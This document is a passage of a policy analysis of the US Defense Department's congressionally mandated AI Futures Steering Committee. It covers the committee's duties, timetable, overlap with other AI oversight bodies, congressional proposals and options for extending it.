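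The committee has no seat reserved for an outside scientist or an AI company. The Secretary may add representatives of "innovation centers within the defense innovation ecosystem", and Congress defined an innovation ecosystem as a regional network of companies, universities and government institutions. That might allow someone who also works at a university or company to join. The people who know most about the next generation of models work for the companies building them, but those companies also want to sell to the department, so it is reasonable to hear their evidence without giving them a vote on the policy.

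### The timetable and the report

Congress gave the Secretary until 1 April 2026, about three and a half months after the act became law, to set up the committee. It must then meet at least once every three months. The committee has six duties, and Basumallik and colleagues estimate that it may meet only three or four times before its report is due.

The Deputy Secretary must send the report to the defence committees and publish the unclassified part. Congress required less openness of the CDAO's Governing Council and the model assessment team. The department can put sensitive material in a classified annex, which will presumably include much of what it knows about adversaries. The forecast and the guardrails would be easier to publish.

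The report has to cover the committee's "findings" on its six duties. Congress did not clearly require the Deputy Secretary to include the full policy or strategy, so a summary of each might be enough. Readers could then learn that the department has a policy on AGI but not what it forbids.

The committee also has no money or staff of its own for this, so its members' offices will have to do the research and drafting. The CDAO's office is an obvious candidate, but in November 2026 an anonymous source told Vincent that several of its senior posts were empty. The department can probably afford to hire a few full-time analysts. Its budget plan for fiscal year 2026 included $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, according to Axios, and the analysts would cost a tiny fraction of that.

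Section 1535 expires on 31 December 2027. If the department set up the committee on time and follows the law, the committee will have met at least seven times by then. Congress set no tasks with deadlines for the 11 months after the report. Basumallik and colleagues suggest using that time to update the policies and put them into practice across the department, which they think could matter more than writing the report.

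The end date removes the legal requirement for the committee and also seems to remove the duty to report. The Deputy Secretary could keep the committee going with a memo. If the department had not delivered the report by the end of 2027, Congress would have to pass a new requirement or persuade the department to deliver it.

### Senator Banks's questions about China

On 3 March 2026, four weeks before the deadline for setting up the committee, Senator Jim Banks of Indiana wrote to Hegseth about it. He published the letter in *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026). Banks noted that many experts expect AI to match or surpass people soon at various tasks, including AI research. He did not claim to know how fast this would happen, and thought the department should prepare for several possibilities. He also wrote that the Chinese company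 DeepSeek had "caught much of our national security community by surprise" in 2025.

Banks suggested six subjects for the committee:

- **China's progress.** Which companies, scientists and suppliers of computing matter most, and how well can the department predict what a Chinese model will do before its release?
- **Chinese views of AI.** Whom do China's leaders listen to, and what do they think of AGI and its risks?
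- **AI that improves AI.** Could this give one country a lasting lead, and how would the United States know that China was close?
- **Security at Chinese developers.** How do their precautions compare with those of American companies such as OpenAI and xAI?
- **Sabotage.** How might China disable or corrupt American AI development, and what defences exist?
- **Secret projects.** Could the United States detect advanced AI in a hidden data centre from its power use, its cooling or the movement of chips?

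Congress does not mention China in section 1535, and only two of the committee's six duties are mainly about adversaries. If the committee followed Banks's list closely, it could spend most of its few meetings on intelligence questions and neglect the department's own use of AI. Banks recognised part of this problem and proposed that the committee tell the intelligence agencies which questions matter most, then use their answers. A group that meets every three months could realistically do that.

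Congress listed technologies that might lead to AGI but did not mention the possibility that AI itself will speed up the research. His question about AI that improves AI fills that gap. A system able to do a researcher's job could help design a better system, which could then do the job faster still. A country that started six months ahead might end up several years ahead. This might not happen, because researchers also need computer chips and time to run experiments, and AI can't easily remove either limit. The answer affects how much warning the department would get, and so how much it has to prepare in advance.

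The question about secret projects is the most practical. A large data centre uses a lot of electricity and gives off heat, so satellites and trade records may reveal it. The committee could ask the Under Secretary for Intelligence, a member, how large a site would have to be before analysts noticed it. If they might miss a site large enough to matter, the department could start collecting better information before anyone agreed on a definition of AGI.

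Banks asked for a staff-level briefing within 60 days, or by 2 May 2026. Neither he nor the department appears to have said publicly whether it took place. A senator's letter does not bind the department, but Basumallik and colleagues find it encouraging. They think sustained interest from even one or two members of Congress could keep the committee on the department's long list of priorities.

### Whether it has met

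As of 30 June 2026, three months after the deadline, no public information showed whether the department had set up the committee or held a meeting, according to Basumallik and colleagues. There was still no public sign of it in early December, by which time a committee that started on time should have met at least twice.

The silence is only weak evidence that the committee doesn't exist, because Congress did not require an announcement and the department has become less open about its AI work in general. When the CDAO's office got its new name in November, its website stopped listing any officials except its head and his deputy. Department spokespeople also declined to tell Vincent who was running the Maven Smart System, one of the military's most important AI platforms.

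Still, if the committee were changing how the department prepares for AGI, some evidence would probably have appeared, such as a memo assigning work to the services or a remark by a member at a hearing. The lack of any makes it more likely that the committee has not started or has not done much yet. The report should give a clearer answer, because the Deputy Secretary has to publish part of it.

### Proposals for fiscal year 2027

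The House and Senate Armed Services Committees wrote their FY2027 bills before the steering committee had reported anything. Neither the Senate bill, *S. 4784* (U.S. Congress, 2026), nor the House bill, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. Congress, 2026), has a section named after the steering committee, so any change to it would have to be in a section on another subject. Basumallik and colleagues discuss both bills but mention no such change.

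The Senate committee's bill would make another body permanent by writing the advisory Science, Technology and Innovation Board into law. It would also require the Chief Information Officer and the assistant secretary responsible for energy to write a strategy for private data centres on military bases, including an estimate of the department's future computing needs. This is close to the steering committee's task of forecasting the infrastructure that AI will need. The bill lists several of the steering committee's members among those to consult, but not the steering committee itself. The strategy would be due on 15 January 2028, two weeks after the steering committee legally ends.

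Representative Pat Harrigan of North Carolina proposed a much larger program, an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" under the CDAO. His *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (U.S. Congress, 2026), dated 16 June, would amend section 238 of the FY2019 act, the law behind much of the JAIC's and the CDAO's authority, and leave section 1535 unchanged. An amendment at that stage is only a request, because the House Rules Committee decides which ones the House may vote on.

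| | Steering committee | Harrigan's initiative |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Deputy Secretary and Vice Chairman | CDAO |
| Staff | None of its own | Specialists, with a special hiring authority |
| Definition of AGI | None | AI that matches or exceeds human experts in a wide variety of fields |
| War games about AGI | Not required | Required, with plans for responding to a crisis |
| Reports to Congress | One | An initial report, then one every year |
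| End date | 31 December 2027 | None |

Harrigan's definition lists specific fields, including cyber attack, persuasion, self-improvement and work related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Testers could measure a model against experts in most of these, which makes his definition more practical than Rounds's. The definition might still miss a system that was excellent at designing weapons but poor at persuading people. Harrigan partly dealt with this by telling the CDAO to define several tiers of AGI.

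He also wanted the CDAO to assess whether the department should run its own highly secure project to develop AGI. That goes well beyond section 1535, which is written on the assumption that the department will adopt advanced AI but does not cover whether it should build its own.

The initiative would have the full-time experts that the steering committee lacks. At least half of its technical staff would need a graduate education in AI or a related field, or equivalent experience, and they would spend time working at leading AI laboratories. But the CDAO ranks well below the steering committee's co-chairs and could not commit the military services to a plan. Harrigan also seems to have had doubts about the office, since he would have required a report on its performance that identified "specific deficiencies".

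The House Armed Services Committee released the final text of the FY2027 act on 8 December 2026 (Smith, *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*, 2026). Congress can wait for the FY2028 act to decide the steering committee's future. On the usual schedule, that act would become law in December 2027, just before section 1535 expires, and by then members of Congress should have had the report for almost a year.

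## What the steering committee adds and what it duplicates

Whether Congress should extend the steering committee depends largely on how much of its work other bodies already do. They do much of it, with the main exceptions being forecasting AGI, judging how close rivals are to it, and working out how it would affect military command.

### The bodies side by side

| Body | Legal basis | Head | Reports to | Staff | Power to block | End date |
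|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JAIC | Memo, then some powers by statute | Director | Chief Information Officer, later probably the Deputy Secretary | More than 200 in 2020 | None | Replaced in 2022 |
| CDAO | Directive and statutes | Chief Digital and AI Officer | Research chief | Its own office | None over the services' projects | None |
| Governing Council | Statute | CDAO | Secretary and Congress | No separate staff known | None | None known |
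| Responsible AI Working Council | Memo | CDAO's office | CDAO | Three people in the Responsible AI Division | None | None |
| Senior review of autonomous weapons | Directive 3000.09 | Policy under secretary | Deputy Secretary, who can waive the review | A working group | Yes, for any of three officials | None |
| Operational test office | Statute | Director | Secretary | 45 civilian posts in September 2025 | Can reject test plans | None |
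| Barrier Removal Board | 2026 AI strategy | Research chief | Deputy Secretary | Not public | None; it waives other bodies' rules | None |
| Model assessment team | Statute | CDAO | Research chief, as the CDAO's superior | Borrowed | Unclear | 31 December 2030 |
| Sandbox task force | Statute | CDAO | Research chief, as the CDAO's superior | Borrowed | None | 1 January 2030 |
| Steering committee | Statute | Deputy Secretary and Vice Chairman | Secretary, with one report to Congress | None of its own | None | 31 December 2027 |

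The CDAO heads three of the other bodies, runs the Responsible AI Working Council and has a seat on the steering committee. That should make contradictions between them less likely, because the same few officials will often draft papers for several of them. But a staff shortage in one office could also slow them all down.

Only the officials who review autonomous weapons can clearly stop a system. The test office can delay a weapon by rejecting its test plan.

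### The six duties, one by one

The steering committee's work on policy for AI more advanced than any in existence partly overlaps with other work in the department. In the same act, Congress told the model assessment team to write guidelines for evaluating "future artificial intelligence models being considered for use". If a company offers the department a model that it has not yet released, both the team and the committee could claim responsibility for it. The CDAO also writes AI policy for the whole department. Only the committee, however, has to write policy on systems that nobody is selling yet.

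The committee's duty to forecast the path to AGI is almost entirely new. No other body in the department appears to have a legal duty to say when AGI might arrive or what would lead to it. The research chief does follow new technology, and the department's outside advisory board could study AGI if Hegseth, Feinberg or Michael asked it to.

American intelligence agencies already study how foreign armed forces use AI, so the committee's study of rivals' progress is new only in its focus on AGI. Representative Harrigan apparently thought the existing work was too scattered. In his June 2026 amendment, he asked Congress to create a permanent analytical cell under the CDAO. The cell would work with the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Security Agency and the CIA, and keep a classified database of China's military AI programmes, their key people and their suppliers. The steering committee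 meets every three months, so it couldn't maintain such a database itself, but its members could order one.

**Effects on operations and commanders.** Under Hegseth's AI strategy, a Joint Staff official already reports every quarter on how the services are working AI into the way they fight. The CDAO's experiments with military commands show what happens when officers use AI in an operation. These reports and experiments deal with existing tools, while the committee has to look further ahead.

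Of the committee's tasks, the strategy with guardrails overlaps most with existing work. Hegseth's strategy covers adoption, the five ethical principles cover conduct, Directive 3000.09 covers human judgment over weapons, and the model assessment framework will cover testing. The committee can still be useful because its guardrails can apply to any advanced AI, including software that only recommends targets and so is not subject to the senior review.

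However, the Barrier Removal Board can waive guardrails that do not come from a statute. If Feinberg ordered by memo that a person must be able to override any AI agent that plans strikes, officials below him could presumably waive the order for a project that was running late, unless he had also exempted it from waivers.

**Threats and countermeasures.** Several bodies have part of this job. Congress told the Governing Council to work out how to keep dangerous models away from adversaries. The National Security Agency (NSA), a Defense Department agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects government secrets, runs an AI Security Center. Congress wrote the center into law in the FY2025 act and a year later told it to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by hostile states (Kraus, 2026, *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*).

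That guidance could help an American company keep Chinese hackers away from its models, and the committee should be able to leave most of that problem to the NSA. The committee also has to deal with problems the guidance would not help with, such as how a Navy captain can hide a ship from Chinese targeting software. The Under Secretary for Intelligence, who oversees the NSA, is a member of the committee and can prevent the two from duplicating each other's work.

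### The White House task force

President Trump also has a task force on AI outside the department, the Super Intelligence Force. In October 2026 he named four officials to lead it: Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director; and Michael, the Defense Department's research chief (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Clayton is also the White House's "AI czar" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*).

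The task force answers to Trump and his chief of staff. Neither it nor the steering committee has a budget, but only the committee has a basis in law. The task force handles the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, religious groups and others, work that has little to do with military training or doctrine.

The task force and the steering committee do overlap on the risks of advanced AI. At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the task force asked the President's science advisers for a report on three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). The last is close to the committee's work on whether people can override AI. The task force has 120 days for its work. If they started on 15 October, they end on 12 February 2027, less than two weeks after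 the committee's report is due.

Michael belongs to both groups and could easily pass drafts between them. If he doesn't, the government may publish two accounts of how to control advanced AI in the same two weeks, written for different readers and possibly using different definitions.

The task force could also affect how the department tests models. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the task force is carrying out a safety accord between the White House and six AI developers, and that Clayton may let industry leaders set up their own body to write safety and security standards. Congress told the model assessment team to use other federal agencies' assessments but did not mention assessments by a private body. The team could accept them, but would then have to decide how far to trust tests run under rules that the companies wrote for themselves.

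### Who must check three invented systems

The gaps are easier to see with particular systems. Under the rules in force at the start of December 2026, consider:

- a chatbot that 5,000 staff use to answer questions from sensitive personnel records;
- a Navy drone, with 60 trained operators, that searches a stretch of coast and attacks missile launchers without asking anyone;
- a newly released frontier model that 40 planners at a combatant command are trying out for drafting campaign plans.

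| Check | Chatbot | Drone | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior review under Directive 3000.09 | No | Yes, twice, unless the Deputy Secretary waives it | No |
| Assessment as a "major" AI system | Yes, by 1 January 2028 | No, too few users | No, too few users |
| Oversight by the operational test office | Unlikely | If the drone is on the office's list | Unlikely |
| Security approval to run on a network | Yes | Yes | Yes |
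| Review by the steering committee | No | No | No |

The chatbot will get a proper assessment, but perhaps only after staff have relied on it for more than a year. Until then, the office that runs the chatbot decides how much to test it.

The drone gets the most scrutiny. The steering committee has no role in approving it, but three of the four officials who take part in its two reviews sit on the committee. If the committee agreed on what a commander must understand about an autonomous weapon before launching it, those three could apply that requirement to the next drone they reviewed.

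The frontier model is the closest of the three to what the steering committee is supposed to prepare for, and it gets the least scrutiny. A security official has to accept the risk of connecting it to the network, but nobody outside the command has to check whether its plans are good. If it proposed a supply route that left a convoy exposed, the security approval would not have caught the mistake, and the planners might miss it too if the model had been right the previous thirty times.

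The command's own lawyers and senior officers may well look carefully at such a pilot. The model assessment team's process for approving uses of AI could also cover it, since Congress did not limit that process to systems with 500 users. However, the process may not exist until June 2027.

The steering committee could close this gap without a new law. It could propose that an outside team test any model above a certain level of capability before officers use it on real plans, even if only a few officers would use it. Feinberg could then order the testing by memo. Several commands trying the same model could share one set of tests, so the delay need not be long.

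### A remit beyond "any existing" system

The U.S. Congress asked for a policy on AI "more advanced than any existing" systems. Companies keep releasing more advanced systems, so the committee's job might shrink with each release.

Only the policy has that limit. The forecast, threat analysis, strategy and study of operational effects concern "advanced", "emerging" or "general purpose" AI, so a new model gives the committee more to examine.

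The literal reading does cause trouble for the policy, which would stop applying to a model on the day of its release. The department would not have to assess the model until it counted as a major system. Until then, no one would be responsible for it, and the frontier model with 40 planners could stay in that position for years.

Congress probably wanted the committee to write rules for systems more advanced than those that exist when it writes, and wanted those rules to stay in force once such systems arrive. It asked for a policy on the "adoption" of these systems, and the department can't adopt a system before someone has built it. The committee could make this clear with one sentence in the policy.

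The rules would still need updating, because a capability that looks extraordinary in 2027 may be ordinary by 2029. Nobody is assigned to update them after the committee's legal basis expires.

### An earlier steering committee

The department set up a similar body in 2014, the Advanced Capabilities and Deterrence Panel, to find technologies and ideas that would preserve the American lead over China and Russia. The Deputy Secretary, the Vice Chairman and the second-ranking official in national intelligence led it together. Work, Winnefeld and O'Sullivan, who had held those posts, wrote in *Steering in the Right Direction in the Military-Technical Revolution* (March 2021) that before the panel existed they had almost no way to coordinate their plans and investments, and that with it they could get the services, commands and intelligence agencies to act together. They credit their "sustained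 focus and leadership" with pushing through early projects such as Maven.

They were judging their own efforts, and Maven might have succeeded without them. But Robert Work signed the memo that created Maven when he was Deputy Secretary, so it is at least plausible that senior attention mattered.

The panel lasted about four years. The department dissolved it in 2018 because its leaders thought that carrying out a new National Defense Strategy would cover the same ground, according to *First Quarter Recommendations* by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary commission that Congress had created to advise on AI. The commission's members thought dissolving the panel had been a mistake, and in 2020 they proposed a Steering Committee on Emerging Technology with the same three leaders and the power to change existing programmes and direct money to risky experiments.

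The commissioners acknowledged that the department could create this committee without Congress. They wanted a law anyway, so that the committee would survive a change of leaders.

Section 236 of the FY2021 NDAA allowed but did not require the Secretary of Defense to set up the steering committee. The committee could recommend a strategy but could not direct money. *DOD*, a short summary of the section, lists its members as the Deputy Secretary, the Vice Chairman, four under secretaries and the Chief Information Officer, and gives its end date as 1 October 2024.

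Congress moved closer to the original proposal in the next year's act. AGORA's *FY2022 NDAA, Section 216* shows that it restored the three joint chairs, required the Director of National Intelligence to agree to the committee's creation, and extended the end date by a year, but kept the word "may".

There is no public sign that the department ever used this permission. Work and colleagues were still asking for the committee almost three months after Congress authorised it. In the summer of 2021 Deputy Secretary Hicks was using a different body, the Innovation Steering Group, to review the military's fragmented efforts to adopt new technology, according to Defense One's *Defense Business Brief* (2021). FedScoop reported that the research chief led the group and that it fed into the Deputy's Management Action Group. In January 2026 Hegseth abolished two defence innovation groups, probably including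 this one.

The permission expired on 1 October 2025, eleven weeks before a requirement to establish the AI Futures Steering Committee became law. Congress named the services' second-ranking officers as members, as the commission had wanted in 2020. But it left out the co-chair from the intelligence agencies, which makes the committee's work on rivals harder, and it did not let the committee direct spending.

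The precedent suggests that this kind of committee works when its chairs want it. Work and his colleagues created their panel because they had a problem they could not solve alone. Feinberg did not ask for the AI Futures Steering Committee, at least in public. Congress can require him to hold meetings but can't make him care about them. The new law also does not do what the commission most wanted a law to do, because the committee ends more than a year before the January 2029 presidential inauguration.

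### Arguments for the committee, and replies

Supporters can point first to the steering committee's rank. If AGI would change how many analysts the Army needs or which networks the Navy must protect, only very senior officials can move the money. Neither the model assessment team nor the CDAO can do that. Basumallik and colleagues add that Pentagon programmes compete fiercely for leaders' attention, and that a required committee could force the department to give some of it to advanced AI. They note that earlier committees spurred action on software modernisation and autonomous systems.

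The Deputy Secretary and the Vice Chairman already run the Deputy's Management Action Group together and could put AGI on its agenda without a new committee. They could have done so at any time since 2018, but there is no public sign that they did. The group deals with disputes from across the department, and it will usually put off a question about 2035 to deal with an urgent budget problem. A separate committee at least sets aside time for AGI.

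Having both a civilian and a military chair is also useful. A decision about how far commanders may rely on AI affects contracts and budgets, which civilians control, and doctrine and training, which officers mostly write. If Feinberg alone proposed that every headquarters keep staff able to plan without AI, the services might treat it as one more order from above. The Vice Chairman could tell him how many people it would require and help persuade the service chiefs. Two chairs could each wait for the other to act, but with only one report to produce, I don't expect that to be the main difficulty.

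The public report may be the committee's most valuable feature. Outside researchers know little about how the department thinks about AGI, and a published forecast would let them point out its errors. Even if the public version is bland, readers would learn whether the committee had chosen a definition of AGI, whether it had given any dates, and whether it had named any system or decision that should change.

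### Arguments against it, and replies

The members are extremely busy and may send subordinates, as Basumallik and colleagues fear, and the committee could become a formality to satisfy Congress. But delegation is normal in the Pentagon, and a vice chief of the Army shouldn't be drafting a paper on neuromorphic computing. Sending a substitute is a problem when the committee has to decide something, because a colonel who can explain the Army's view of AI planning tools can't agree to retrain every division staff. Feinberg could let deputies do the preparation and require the named members to attend when there is a decision to make.

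The lack of staff is a harder objection to answer. The members' offices employ many capable people, and Feinberg could assign five of them to the committee at any time. But forecasting AI takes specialists. The department has trouble counting the ones it has, and the CDAO's few experts already have to write the assessment framework. Without full-time analysts, the committee will probably rely on contractors or on briefings from AI companies that want to sell to the department.

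Congress set only a minimum number of meetings, and the committee can meet as often as every week, which weakens the objection that it will meet too rarely. If it held only the three or four meetings required before the report, it would have to cover one or two of its six duties at each, and the policy on AGI might get an afternoon. That would give members enough time to approve good work prepared beforehand but too little to do it themselves.

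A definition of AGI is also missing. Kraus says AGI commonly means AI that could automate most jobs that now require human thinking, while Senator Rounds's bill described it as AI that matches human intelligence across most cognitive tasks. A model could fit the bill's description but not Kraus's. For example, it might beat most people on every written test of military planning and still be unable to do a planner's job for a month, because it loses track of its instructions or can't tell when to ask for help.

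Congress may have been wise not to choose between definitions of AGI, since one from 2025 could already look odd. The committee could set several thresholds and say what the department should do at each. Members could then plan without agreeing on which threshold counts as AGI.

Hegseth has complained that councils multiply while nobody is accountable, and the Responsible AI Working Council's lapse shows that a body can exist on paper and do nothing for months. The complaint has some force against the committee's strategy and part of its policy, which duplicate other bodies' work, but much less against the forecast, which nobody else has to write.

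### Alternatives

Congress could make the committee permanent. Its forecast will age quickly, so a single report in January 2027 will be of little use to someone planning a budget in 2029. A permanent committee could update the forecast every year and raise the thresholds in its policy. But the Governing Council has a lasting basis in law, and outsiders still can't tell what it has decided. If Congress extends the committee, it should therefore keep the public report, make it yearly, and pay for a few analysts. An end date around 2030 would be better than none, since it would force Congress to review the results.

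Another option is to strengthen the CDAO and set its reporting line in law. NSCAI recommended this for the JAIC in 2020. The commissioners cited the Strategic Capabilities Office, which finds new military uses for existing technology. It had reported to various officials since 2012, and Congress restored its direct line to the Deputy Secretary in the FY2020 act. The commissioners believed the earlier direct line had given the office the visibility and resources to prove itself.

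Congress seems to have given the JAIC such a reporting line in January 2021, but Feinberg was still able to move its successor in 2025. A new provision would have to give the department less discretion. Congress could reuse the words "without intervening authority", which the Congressional Research Service quotes from the provision on the Defense Innovation Unit.

The CDAO works on AI every day. Harrigan's amendment would build on that by giving it specialists in AGI, and would require it to explain to Congress each year which of its targets it had missed. But the CDAO's main job is to get AI into use. Cameron Stanley, its head, opened his testimony to a House subcommittee in May 2026 by saying he wanted to show how the office was equipping the department's most demanding users (Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*). An official with that job may find it awkward to forecast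 that the tools will soon be too dangerous to hand out. Reporting directly to the Deputy Secretary would not remove this conflict, and it did not give the CDAO power over the services when it did so before.

The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could ask GAO to study how different reporting lines affect the department's ability to deploy AI safely and quickly. Nobody has measured this, so the study would be worth doing before Congress writes another reporting line into law.

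The third possibility is to widen the model assessment team's job. Congress could keep the 500-user threshold for ordinary office software and drop it for AI that influences decisions about using force, controls important networks or exceeds a set level of capability. The team would then cover the frontier model used by 40 planners. This would add to its work, so Congress would have to fund some testers. The team would be poorly suited to forecasting, because its members mostly run networks and buy equipment.

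Of the three, widening the assessments looks the most urgent, because commands can already try out powerful models that nobody outside has to test. It does not replace the steering committee, because a tester can find out that a model gives bad advice about supply routes but can't decide how many officers the Army should train to plan without one. That decision needs the people who control the department's forces and budget, and the committee is currently the only body that has to bring them together to discuss AGI. I would extend the committee for a few years with a small staff if the January report contains a real forecast and at least one recommendation that Feinberg has acted on. If it contains neither, I would spend the money on testers instead.
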